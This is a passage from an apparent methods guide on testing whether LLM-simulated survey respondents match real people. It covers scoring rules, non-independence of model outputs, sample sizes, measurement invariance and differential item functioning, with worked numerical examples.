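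Plain accuracy rewards giving everyone the most common answer. A proper scoring rule is a better measure because it gives the best expected score to a forecast that matches the true share of people giving each answer. One such rule adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what the person chose, so lower scores are better. If 70% of people with a certain profile say yes, a forecast of 100% yes has an expected score of 0.60, and a forecast of 70% yes has 0.42. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes an audit that uses such a rule and compares models with the answer frequencies of other respondents and with a regression on the same profile.

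### Why 1,000 outputs are not 1,000 people

The usual formulas for statistical uncertainty assume that respondents are independent, but outputs from one model share that model's errors. Generating more outputs narrows the confidence interval without correcting those errors. If a model puts support for a policy at 60% when it is really 50%, 1,000 outputs give an interval of about 57% to 63%, and 10,000 give one of about 59% to 61%. Both exclude the true value. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that generating too many answers leads to overconfident conclusions for this reason.

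Repeated answers from one persona also don't add people to the sample. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people after accounting for the persona. Lam and colleagues counted the 30 sets of answers for each Singaporean as 30 separate respondents in some of their significance tests. One test compared two ways of prompting whose distances from the real answers differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave a t-value of 11.9, which looks like very strong evidence of a difference. If the 30 sets for each person had been identical, the correct value would have been about 2.2.

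The wording of the prompt also affects many personas in the same way. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, asked simulated shoppers whether they would buy sneakers, using 50 paraphrases of the same message. They split the paraphrases in half and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half to the other. A valid test should find a difference 5% of the time. For most of the ten models, a standard test with 50 personas found one in more than half of the trials.

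One solution is to treat paraphrases as the independent units. For each pair of paraphrases, one per message, the researcher averages the difference in answers over all personas, then averages these differences across pairs to get the result. The researcher then flips the sign of each pair's difference at random, recalculates the overall average, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. An exact version of the test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level, because five pairs allow only 32 combinations of signs, which makes the smallest possible p-value 2/32, or about 6%. Extra paraphrases also help more than extra repeats. With 50 personas, one model's preference between sneakers and boots was detected every time using 20 paraphrases and five repeats, but only 49% of the time using five paraphrases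 and 20 repeats.

In a comparison with humans, a bootstrap can account for uncertainty from both the sample of people and the choice of prompt wordings. The researcher draws people at random with replacement, keeping each person's real and simulated answers together, draws prompt wordings in the same way, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the claim is about language models in general, the researcher should also draw models this way, but this is only informative with many models. With two or three, it is better to report each separately, since models can differ. Helm and Priebe found that two models of the same size, Mistral-8B and Qwen-3-8B, preferred opposite products.

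Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, because they can all share an error, which resampling the models won't reveal. Bang and colleagues combined sixteen models and found the combination as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

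### Sample sizes and thresholds

The number of real people limits how small an error a test can detect, because adding simulated answers doesn't make the estimate of real people's answers more precise. The table shows roughly how many real people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an error in an item at the 5% significance level. It assumes equal numbers of real and simulated respondents, and a standard deviation of one step in the answers of people with the same level of the trait.

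| What the test should detect | Error of 0.4 steps | Error of 0.2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| An error in one chosen item | 100 | 390 |
| An error in any one of 20 items | 190 | 750 |
| A difference in error between two groups, one chosen item | 200 per group | 780 per group |
| A difference in error between two groups, any one of 20 items | 370 per group | 1,490 per group |

The second and fourth rows use a stricter threshold for each item, since 20 tests produce more false alarms than one. All the figures are optimistic because they are based on the latent trait being known exactly, when it is actually estimated from a handful of items. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 200 people per group when fitting a model with loadings and intercepts. Researchers should base the sample size on the variation in human answers, since simulated answers usually vary too little and make small samples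 look sufficient.

National surveys often include too few members of a group to provide samples of these sizes. All 730 groups that Kumagae and Kaneko formed from the American part of the World Values Survey had at least 100 people, but only 203 had at least 200. Before simulating anything, a researcher should therefore decide which few groups matter and recruit more of their members if necessary. The researcher should not count a group as passing the test if it is too small to be tested.

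The researcher should also decide in advance how large an error would matter. With large samples, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, and with small ones a serious error may not be. Suppose an error of 0.3 steps would change the study's conclusions. If the interval for the error runs from −0.1 to 0.2, the item passes. If it runs from 0.4 to 0.7, the item fails. If it runs from −0.1 to 0.5, the data are inconclusive, although many researchers would report "no significant difference" and treat the item as sound.

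Thresholds chosen after the results are known are easy to manipulate, because researchers can vary a simulation in many ways with little effort. Three persona wordings, two option orders, two ways of grouping the items, two reasoning settings and three models make 72 versions of the same study, and one of them may pass by luck. Researchers can try as many versions as they like on one part of the human data, provided they then fix the procedure and test it on people whose data they have not used. Bang and colleagues froze their protocol before repeating their analysis on two later polls. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes a smaller precaution, which was to freeze the set of 18 question pairs before the pilot and not expand it after the results came in.

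## Testing whether answers reflect the same underlying values

Once researchers have collected answers from both people and simulations, they can test whether the answers depend on the same values in the same way. The usual method is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, trace it to a 1971 paper by Karl Jöreskog. Social scientists have mostly used it to compare countries, languages or survey years. For a simulation, the two groups are the human reference sample and the simulated respondents.

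### One model for both groups

"Confirmatory" means that the researcher states in advance which items measure which trait. The model is the earlier equation for an expected answer, plus an error term:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The error covers whatever affects one answer but not the others, such as a misread word. Since nobody can observe the trait, the software works backwards from the relations among the answers. If two items have only the trait in common, their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together, should be

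covariance = loading of item 1 × loading of item 2 × variance of the trait

If two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 and the trait variance is 1, their covariance should be 0.40. The software searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the observed covariances. Four items have ten variances and covariances, while the model has eight unknowns (four loadings and four error variances), so it can fail to fit the data. Three items have six variances and covariances for six unknowns, so the model fits almost any answers perfectly. This is one reason to use at least four items per value.

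A trait has no natural unit, so researchers often set its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in the human group. The software can then estimate the simulated group's mean and standard deviation only by assuming that some items work the same way in both groups. The test therefore compares items with each other, and can show that one of four tradition items is inconsistent with the other three. But if a simulation raises the answers to all four in proportion to their loadings, the statistical model fits perfectly and the simulated people appear more traditional. Likewise, if every loading is 1.5 times too large, the simulated people's values appear to have a standard deviation 1.5 times as large.

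A paired design helps here, because each simulated respondent should have the values of the person it represents. Any difference in the mean or spread of the trait is then an error too, even if the items pass every test. (Paired answers are not independent, as the multigroup model assumes. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that repeated answers from the same people need a single model covering both sets, and the same applies to pairs that resemble each other closely.)

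### Four steps of increasing strictness

The researcher fits the model several times, each time forcing more of it to be equal in the two groups.

| Step | What must be equal | What passing permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | No comparison between the groups yet |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Comparing how the trait varies with age, income and so on |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Comparing average levels of the trait |
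| Residual | Error variances as well | Comparing the spread and reliability of raw scale scores |

A simulation that passes the metric step but fails the scalar step is like a Celsius thermometer compared with a Kelvin one. Their degrees are the same size but their zero points differ, so a rise of ten degrees means the same on both, but a reading of ten degrees does not. Similarly, the simulation's scores may correctly show how the importance people place on tradition rises with age, but not whether simulated people are more traditional than real ones.

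Leitgöb and colleagues stress that comparable scores need not be equal. A simulation can pass the scalar step and still portray everyone as half a standard deviation too traditional. Passing only shows that the difference is in the trait and not in particular items.

Most researchers skip the residual step, because Leitgöb and colleagues find that it adds nothing to comparisons of the trait itself. Unequal error variances don't affect the average score either, since errors average out to zero, but they do affect how much raw scores vary and how strongly those scores correlate with other variables. The step is therefore more useful for testing simulations than for comparing countries, because simulated answers often contain too little random variation.

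### What unequal loadings and intercepts do

Suppose a tradition scale is the average of four items, each with a loading of 0.8 among real people, and older people are half a standard deviation more traditional than younger people. Older people then score 0.4 steps higher (0.8 × 0.5) on each item and on the scale. If an item's loading is 1.2 in the simulation, the same difference in the trait produces a gap of 0.6 steps on that item, 50% larger than the real gap.

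An intercept error instead shifts the scale average. If simulated people answer one of the four items 0.3 steps too high, the average rises by 0.075 (0.3 ÷ 4). A researcher would conclude that simulated people are about 0.09 standard deviations more traditional than real people (0.075 ÷ 0.8), which may be too little to matter. The gap between older and younger people doesn't change unless the error is larger for one age group.

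| Error in the simulation | Gap between older and younger people on the scale |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Loading of 1.2 on all four items | 0.60 |
| Loading of 1.2 on one item | 0.45 |
| One item 0.3 too high for everyone | 0.40 |
| One item 0.3 too high for older people only | 0.475 |

The metric step can't detect the largest error in the table, because all four loadings are wrong by the same factor. To find it, the researcher has to compare the spread of the trait in the two groups, or the age gap itself.

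### Judging the fit

At each step, the researcher asks how much worse the model fits with the new restriction. The basic measure is chi-square (χ²), which grows with the distance between the observed data and what the model implies. But it also grows with the sample. Leitgöb and colleagues report that tests based on it are often too strict, because with many respondents they reject models over trivial differences. Researchers therefore rely on two indices derived from chi-square. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than one in which the items are unrelated:

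CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of ways the data can contradict the model. The zeros mark the model in which the items are unrelated. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower values are better.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) applied the usual thresholds to simulated Britons. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, impersonated people described by little more than age and gender, and each of the four studies had about 300 simulated and 300 real respondents. A statistical model was acceptable if its CFI was at least .90 and its RMSEA at most .08. A further step passed if CFI fell by no more than .010 and RMSEA rose by no more than .015.

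The two criteria can give different results. In a questionnaire about people's confidence with information technology, forcing the loadings to be equal lowered CFI from .953 to .937, which fails, and raised RMSEA from .084 to .096, which passes. Cipriani and colleagues called this partial support. Deciding in advance which index counts, or requiring both, would be better.

A small change in fit is also weak evidence of invariance if the model fitted badly to begin with. When Cipriani and colleagues compared simulated men with simulated women on a climate questionnaire, the configural model had a CFI of only .827. They still concluded that the data showed configural and partial metric invariance.

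RMSEA can improve when the researcher adds restrictions. In *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts* (2026), 1,434 people were eligible to complete a depression questionnaire six times. Requiring equal loadings across the six waves lowered RMSEA by .031. Each restriction adds a degree of freedom, so if the restrictions are nearly true, the misfit per degree of freedom falls.

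CFI's denominator grows as the items correlate more strongly, so the same added misfit lowers CFI less. This weakness matters especially for simulations, because simulated answers often correlate too strongly. Suppose a restriction increases the factor model's misfit (χ² − df) by 30. If the misfit of the model that treats the items as unrelated is 2,000, CFI falls by .015 and the step fails. If stronger correlations raise that figure to 4,000, CFI falls by only .0075 and the step passes.

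Both indices describe the whole questionnaire, so they can miss a problem with a single item. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) compares English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathetic people find a technology. CFI fell by only .003 at the metric step and .007 at the scalar step, although one item had a considerably higher loading in Chinese. Even when a questionnaire passes, researchers should check each item's loading and intercept and work out how any differences would affect their conclusions.

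Some studies instead compare the loadings with Tucker's congruence, which is 1 when the loadings in two groups have the same pattern. By convention, values from .85 to .94 indicate fair similarity, and higher values indicate equal factors. But congruence doesn't depend on the overall size of the loadings. If all four loadings rise from 0.8 to 1.2, congruence is still 1, even though the simulation exaggerates every gap by half.

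The congruence between two human samples is a useful ceiling here too. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, split a large sample of people in half and analyzed the halves the same way as their simulated respondents. Congruence between the halves was .988 on a 20-item personality test, so a simulation that scores .85 on that test falls well short of what a second human sample would score, even though .85 is usually labeled "fair".

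### Coarse scales and partial failures

The model treats answers as continuous, but people choose from a few steps. Researchers often ignore this for scales with five or more steps, which is reasonable if the answers are spread out. When answers pile up at one end, an ordinal model is safer. It assumes that each person has a continuous tendency to agree and that the answer moves up a step whenever this tendency crosses a threshold. A six-step scale has five thresholds, which replace the intercept. The test then checks whether loadings and thresholds are equal. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that the software can standardise either the total variation or the error variation, and that invariance under one choice doesn't imply invariance under the other. Researchers should report which one they used.

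Ordinal models are hard to fit when simulated people never use some steps of the answer scale. If none of them chooses "not like me at all", the data contain no information about the lowest threshold. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from a company in the field, records such cases as evidence that the simulation has collapsed the scale. Merging the unused step with its neighbour in both samples makes the analysis possible but hides this failure, so researchers should report both the merge and the unused step.

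Full invariance is rare even among human groups, but partial invariance may be enough to compare average levels of a trait. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this may take only two items with equal loadings and intercepts. The researcher lets the loadings or intercepts of other items differ between the groups, usually starting with the item for which this most improves the model's fit. Some studies have found two equal items insufficient, while a detailed simulation study in 2019 found that partial invariance works well under many conditions. The comparison must use the model's estimate of the trait, because a plain average of the answers still includes the items that differ between the groups.

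However, two sound items out of four are a weak basis for judging a simulation. Suppose simulated people answer two tradition items 0.3 steps too high and match real people on the other two. They may be as traditional as real people, with the first two items faulty, or they may be more traditional, with the other two items failing to show it. The statistical model fits equally well in both cases, so the researcher needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a paired design or items that earlier tests found to be sound. The item-level methods in the next section face the same problem.

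**Approximate invariance.** Other methods allow small differences everywhere. The Bayesian version gives each difference a prior distribution centred on zero instead of fixing it at exactly zero. With a prior variance of 0.01, for example, about 95% of the differences should lie within ±0.2. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend this method when there are many small differences that cancel out, as with dozens of countries. They caution against it when differences are large or systematic, because it pulls a faulty item towards the average and pushes sound items away from their true values. A language model's errors are often systematic, so the method is poorly suited to simulations.

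The alignment method estimates the model separately for each group, then finds the trait means and spreads that leave the fewest loadings and intercepts differing between groups. As a rule of thumb, it works if fewer than 20% of these differ, though it has sometimes worked when half did. If a simulation distorts three of four items in the same direction, alignment will tend to treat those three as sound and the fourth as faulty, because that solution has the fewest faulty items.

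### Adding social groups

Comparing all real people with all simulated people can't show whether the simulation represents one social group worse than another. That requires at least four groups, such as real younger people, real older people, and simulated versions of each. The first step is to compare the two real groups, because the simulation should reproduce any difference between them.

The table shows intercepts for the item on religious and family customs. Each intercept is the answer expected from people with the same, average level of traditionalism.

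| | Younger | Older | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Simulation A | 4.3 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Simulation B | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Simulation C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Group-specific distortion is the error for one group minus the error for the other:

distortion = (simulated older − real older) − (simulated younger − real younger)

Simulation A answers 0.3 too high in both age groups, so its distortion is zero and the comparison between the groups is still correct. Simulation B is accurate for younger people but 0.3 too high for older ones, which gives a distortion of 0.3. Simulation C shows no age difference where a real one exists, and its distortion is −0.3. To test for distortion, the researcher fits one model in which the simulation's error must be the same in both age groups and another in which it can differ, then compares how well they fit. The same procedure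 works for loadings.

Many studies run only half of this test. Cipriani and colleagues checked whether simulated men and women answered in equivalent ways, but did not report the same check for real men and women. Simulation C would pass a simulation-only test perfectly because it treats both age groups alike. Simulation A would fail a strict version, even though it reproduces the human pattern.

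Four groups of 200 require 400 real people, which is more than many studies have. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a model that needs fewer because it estimates one set of loadings for everyone. It predicts each answer from the trait and from variables for the respondent's group. A researcher could include one variable for being simulated, one for being older and one for being both. The group-specific distortion is the effect of this third variable on an item when the trait is held constant. But the standard version assumes equal loadings, so it will miss a simulation that exaggerates differences within one group.

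### How simulated data can mislead the test

An item that gets the same answer every time has no loading, and this can happen to much of a questionnaire. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality test 100 times and had to drop 18 items because their answers never varied.

The way researchers collect the answers can cause this. If they always take the model's most likely answer, the persona determines every response and the error term vanishes. Milano and Marocco instead draw each answer at random from the model's probabilities, which they consider essential for factor analysis. Averaging also reduces random error. Cipriani and colleagues averaged each simulated person's answers to three differently worded prompts. If the random errors in the three answers are independent, averaging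 cuts the error variance to a third, so the data look more orderly than one respondent's answers would.

Random draws add variation to each item separately, so they can't restore the links between answers that are lost when the model answers each item in a separate call.

**Too much consistency.** Researchers usually report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha. For k items that vary equally and have an average correlation of r, it is

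alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If four items have an average correlation of 0.3 in human answers, their alpha is 0.63, which most researchers would consider weak. If the average correlation is 0.8 in the simulation, alpha is 0.94, which would be excellent for a human scale. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that such overly coherent answers make a scale look more reliable than the human data justify. The simulation should match the human alpha, so a higher or lower alpha is an error.

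Items can have high reliability without measuring the right thing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Reliability (alpha) was sometimes acceptable, but the fit of the factor model (CFI and RMSEA) was far from acceptable. High factor loadings can be just as misleading. In *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's answers to a mood questionnaire had high loadings but fitted the factor model poorly.

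When simulated answers are nearly identical across items, software fitting a statistical model to them may find no solution, or one with impossible values such as a negative error variance. The same can happen when the model's parameters are forced to be equal across very different groups. In Cipriani and colleagues' climate study, the last step produced a solution with impossible values. If the same statistical model works in the human sample but not in the simulated one, that counts as a failure of the simulation, just as constant answers do.

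**Small samples.** A small study can pass every step because it has too little data to detect a failure. The human sample in *Plausible but Not Valid* was 263 Lithuanian employees, and 81% of the paper's demographic comparisons had too little power to detect a small difference. Adding simulated respondents doesn't make up for a shortage of real ones. With 300 real people and 10,000 simulated ones, the simulated answers also dominate the shared loadings and the fit indices, so it's better to use equal numbers of each.

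Researchers can check the power of their test by adding a known error to the human data. They split the human sample at random, raise 30% of one half's answers to one item by one step, and run the full test on the two halves. This raises the item's average in that half by nearly 0.3, or by less if many answers are already at the top of the scale. Repeating this with a few hundred random splits shows how often the test detects an error of that size. If it rarely does, passing the test is only weak evidence that the simulation's answers reflect the same underlying values as people's answers.

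### Is invariance too strict for values?

Many comparisons of values across countries fail at the scalar step, and some researchers blame the test. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much of the failure arises mathematically because survey scales have fixed ends. A group whose average is near one end has little room to vary. For a yes/no question, the variance is the share of "yes" answers times the share of "no" answers, which is 0.25 when half the group says yes but 0.0475 when 95% do. Correlations and loadings can therefore differ between groups even if everyone understands the question the same way.

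They also argue that these failures don't affect how a values scale relates to other things, such as a country's institutions. Welzel had made a similar case years earlier, in a reply that Rudnev (2016) published on his website under the title *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. Welzel argued that demanding "internal coherence" leads scholars to reject measures with strong "external linkages" to the things those measures ought to predict.

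Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and colleagues base this on a mistaken view of values scales as formative. The items on a formative scale together define the concept, much as burglaries and frauds add up to a crime rate, so they don't need to correlate. Invariance testing assumes a reflective scale, on which a person's values produce the answers. Meuleman and colleagues find too little theoretical support for the formative view and point out that formative scales are hard to validate. They add that comparing how scores relate to external variables across groups already assumes that the scores mean the same thing in each group.

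In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (2023), Fischer, Karl and colleagues agree that researchers shouldn't apply a single statistical tool narrowly, but argue that a scale can predict what it should and still be biased. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert defend their earlier claim with a mathematical proof.

The arithmetic argument helps to explain a simulation's failure, but it is still a failure. When Lam and colleagues' simulated Singaporeans all called bribery "never justifiable", the lack of variation didn't prove that the model understood the question differently. But real Singaporeans' answers did vary, and the simulated answers can't be used to study how. A difference in averages between a person and a simulation of that person is also an error, even though such a difference between two countries may be genuine.

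External links are also weaker evidence for simulations than for people. A constant shift in the answers doesn't affect correlations, so a strong link can't rule out an intercept error. If the persona prompt mentions churchgoing, a link between churchgoing and the simulated tradition score may only reflect the prompt. Chidichimo and colleagues therefore compare each link's strength with its strength among real people, and count a link that is too strong as an error.

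Not every study needs scalar invariance. Equal loadings are enough to study how the importance people place on tradition varies with age, and a poll on a single policy needs no invariance.

### Does a model have values to measure?

Sühr and colleagues object to giving human tests to language models at all. They compare it to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and calibrate test items on a particular human population, so there is no reason to expect the items to measure the same trait, or any trait, in a model.

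Under the psychometrician William Meredith's formal definition, a test is invariant if, at any given level of the trait, the answers have the same distribution in every group. GPT-4's answers did not come close to meeting this definition when compared with people's. For the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", the loading on open-mindedness was .60 among 470 people and .25 across the model's 100 runs, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in people's answers (.60²) and about 6% of the variance in the model's.

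Sühr and colleagues also explain why matching human averages is weak evidence, since a model can match them by giving the same answer to every question. Personality tests include reversed items, such as "tends to be quiet" for extraversion, where agreeing lowers the score. On a test with equal numbers of normal and reversed items, a model that always answers 4 out of 5 scores 4 on the normal items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Human averages are also near the middle of the scale.

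This is a strong argument against claims about a model's own personality. But users of a simulation only need answers that they can analyse as if they came from people, even if the model itself isn't traditional. Ye and colleagues similarly use "construct" in their study of models to mean a systematic pattern of responses, not an inner state. Prompts can specify whether the model should simulate a person or describe itself. One prompt in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) tells the model to answer as a typical human and not as an AI, while another asks it to find something in its experience as a language model that corresponds to the question.

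The GPT-4 experiment also had no personas. It treated 100 runs of one model as 100 people, so the simulated respondents differed only through chance and earlier answers in the same run. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about simulations in which the personas differ. But Sühr and colleagues report that they did not find invariance in their earlier experiments with personas either, so personas alone don't solve the problem.

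Simulated respondents can also have a trait in a literal sense. Milano and Marocco trained small additions to two open models so that a person's scores on five personality traits steer the answers. The researcher knows each simulated person's traits exactly and can change them to see how the answers change. This meets part of the objection, because the traits demonstrably cause the answers. But the traits may not affect answers the way they do in people, and on new items the loadings still matched the human loadings less closely than those from a second human sample would.

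With an ordinary persona prompt, nobody knows whether anything inside the model corresponds to the trait, but researchers can use the test without knowing this. Sühr and colleagues point out that when loadings differ, the item might work differently for models or the trait might not exist in them, and that the item is unusable either way. If the loadings and intercepts match, researchers can use the simulated answers for the comparisons that the test covers.

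## Finding the questions a simulation distorts

A questionnaire can pass an invariance test as a whole even if the simulation distorts one or two of its items. To find those items, researchers test each one for differential item functioning (DIF). They check whether real and simulated people who hold the underlying value equally strongly answer the item differently.

The methods come from exams. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American exam maker, uses them to find questions that may be unfair. ETS compares a focal group, such as female or African American examinees, with a reference group, generally male or white examinees. In a test of a simulation, real people are the reference group and simulated respondents are the focal group. An exam maker who finds differential item functioning (DIF) suspects the question, but in this test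 DIF is a reason to suspect the simulation.

### Matching real and simulated people

To compare respondents with the same level of the trait, researchers need an observable substitute for it. A common one is the rest score, the sum of a respondent's answers to every item on the scale except the one being tested. For example, to test the item on religious and family customs in a ten-item tradition scale, the researcher adds up each respondent's other nine answers, then puts real and simulated respondents with similar sums in the same group.

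Leaving out the tested item keeps its own error out of the matching score, but some researchers include it. *Exploring differential item functioning in the SF-36*, a study of a health questionnaire, did so because earlier work had found that this reduces bias. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that the total score works well under the Rasch model, in which all items have the same loading, because the total then contains all the information the answers give about the trait. If no item has DIF, respondents with the same total are equally likely to agree with an item, even if one group is more traditional on average. This does not hold for the rest score, or for the total when loadings differ.

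Matching also requires real and simulated people with similar scores. If the simulated people cluster around typical scores, the most and least traditional real people have no counterparts and drop out of the comparison. Researchers should report how many people they lose this way, since the simulation may be least accurate for them.

### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The simplest test compares the odds of agreeing, which are the number of respondents who agree divided by the number who disagree. Here are invented results for one item, with 100 real and 100 simulated people in each stratum:

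| Rest score | Real people who agree | Simulated people who agree | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 10 | 2.25 |
| Middle | 50 | 30 | 2.33 |
| High | 80 | 60 | 2.67 |

In the middle stratum, the odds are 50/50 = 1 for real people and 30/70 = 0.43 for simulated people, so the odds ratio is 2.33. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the strata into a common odds ratio:

common odds ratio = Σ (real agree × simulated disagree / n) / Σ (real disagree × simulated agree / n)

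The sums run over the strata, and n is the number of respondents in each stratum, which is 200 here. The numerator is 20 × 90/200 + 50 × 70/200 + 80 × 40/200 = 42.5. The denominator is 80 × 10/200 + 50 × 30/200 + 20 × 60/200 = 17.5. The common odds ratio is 42.5/17.5 = 2.43. Among respondents whose other answers are equally traditional, the odds of agreeing are about two and a half times as high for real people as for simulated ones.

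ETS converts the odds ratio to a scale on which zero means no DIF and negative values mean that the focal group agrees (or, in an exam, answers correctly) less often than it should:

D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(common odds ratio)

The example gives −2.09. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, list the classes that exam makers use to judge the size of such effects, regardless of sign. For items with several answer steps, they use a standardised difference, explained in the section on rating scales below.

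| Class | Two possible answers (D-DIF) | Three or more steps (standardised difference) |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 | Below 0.17, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | All other cases | 0.17 to 0.25, and significant |
| C, large | At least 1.5, and significantly above 1 | At least 0.25, and significant |

With a standard error of 0.45, the 95% interval for the example runs from about −3.0 to −1.2, so the effect belongs in class C. But an item outside class C may still have DIF. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the class C rule often misses DIF even in large samples.

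If a second item had the two columns swapped, 10, 30 and 60 real people would agree with it in the three strata, compared with 20, 50 and 80 simulated people. Its common odds ratio would be 17.5/42.5 = 0.41 and its D-DIF would be 2.09, an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Average agreement with the two items would be 15%, 40% and 70% in the three strata for both real and simulated people, so someone who looked only at the averages would see no distortion.

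DIF alone does not identify its cause. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few geometry questions. Matching examinees on their scores mostly matches them on algebra, so a fair geometry question can show DIF if the groups differ in geometry. Similarly, suppose only one item on a tradition scale mentions religion. If a simulation makes people as traditional as they really are but less religious, only that item will show DIF. The simulation is still wrong, but the error concerns religion and may appear wherever religion matters.

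### Errors that depend on the strength of the value

The Mantel-Haenszel method works best for uniform DIF, in which the odds ratio is about the same at every level of the trait. Simulations often exaggerate the differences between people with low and high levels of the trait, which produces non-uniform DIF. Suppose each stratum has 100 real and 100 simulated people. In the lowest, middle and highest strata, 20, 50 and 80 real people agree, compared with 5, 50 and 95 simulated people. The odds ratios are 4.75, 1 and 0.21, but the common odds ratio is exactly 1, so the method detects no DIF.

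Logistic regression can detect both kinds:

log odds of agreeing = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × simulated + b₃ × score × simulated

"Simulated" is 1 for simulated respondents and 0 for real ones. The coefficient b₂ measures uniform DIF and b₃ measures non-uniform DIF. With the strata scored −1, 0 and 1, the exaggerating simulation has a b₂ of 0 and a b₃ of 1.56. The log odds rise by 1.39 from one stratum to the next among real people and by 2.94 in the simulation.

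The researcher fits the model first with only the score, then with b₂ added, and then with b₃ added as well. A clear improvement in fit from adding b₂ indicates uniform DIF, and one from adding b₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. When b₃ is not zero, b₂ measures the gap only at a score of zero, so the researcher should centre the score on its average.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives a reason to expect non-uniform DIF. On a personality test, more than half of the items had significantly different loadings for twins than for the people they represented, and the twins' loadings were often higher. However, looking for both kinds of DIF somewhat reduces power. In computer experiments, *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection* (Kondratek and Grudniewska) found that the Mantel-Haenszel test detects uniform DIF more often than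 a test based on item response models, but non-uniform DIF less often. It makes sense to use the Mantel-Haenszel test alongside a method that can find exaggeration.

When researchers test for DIF with regression, they often judge its size by how much R² improves when the source and its interaction with the score are added. *Psychometric Analysis and Cross‐Cultural Comparisons*, a study of a humour questionnaire, counts an improvement below 0.035 as negligible and one of at least 0.070 as large. These classes can contradict those of ETS. The first worked item has a common odds ratio of 2.43, which is large by the ETS rule, but McFadden's R² (the version used in that study) improves by only about 0.027, which is negligible. Wallin and Huang warn against using one method's cut-offs for another. The differences in agreement, which are 10, 20 and 20 percentage points here, are easier to interpret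 than either class.

### Rating scales

Many values questionnaires offer five or six answer steps. Splitting the answers into "agree" and "disagree" would discard information, so Maeda and Lu use the average difference between matched respondents:

standardised difference = Σ (weight × (simulated average − real average)) / standard deviation of the answers

The weight of each stratum is its share of the focal group, here the simulated respondents. If simulated people answer an item 0.3 steps higher than matched real people and the standard deviation is 1.1, the standardised difference is 0.27, which counts as large if it is statistically significant. But these weights understate errors at the ends of the scale if few simulated people fall there. If the simulation is meant to represent a population, the real people's shares are better weights.

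Item response models replace the observed score with an estimate of the trait. For an answer scale with ordered steps, a common form is

log odds of answering step r or higher = loading × trait − threshold for r + error of the simulation at r

The error term applies only to simulated respondents. If it is the same at every step, it shifts all their answers up or down; if it varies, they choose some parts of the scale too often. For example, simulated respondents who avoid both ends of a six-step scale choose step 2 or above too often and step 6 too rarely, though their average answer may still be correct. Letting the loading differ between the real and simulated groups tests for non-uniform DIF.

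*Assessing the effect of child's gender on their father–mother perception*, a study of a questionnaire on children's quality of life, describes a widely available procedure for finding items that work differently across groups. The software first estimates each respondent's trait from all the items, then tests each item with a version of logistic regression for ordered answers. It estimates the trait again, letting the flagged items work differently in each group, and repeats the tests until it flags the same items twice in a row.

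Researchers can also estimate the loadings and thresholds only from people and hold them fixed while judging the simulated answers. This keeps the simulated answers from influencing the standard used to judge them, which is a risk when simulated respondents far outnumber real ones. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) describes such a human-calibrated scale. Large human samples already exist for some clinical scales. For example, *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric patients, reports parameters for a depression questionnaire from 41,714 people.

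### Distortion in one social group

A simulation may distort an item for older people but not for younger ones. Testing each age group separately and comparing the lists of flagged items is a poor way to find this, because an error can be just above the significance threshold in one group and just below it in the other. A direct test includes both groups in one regression:

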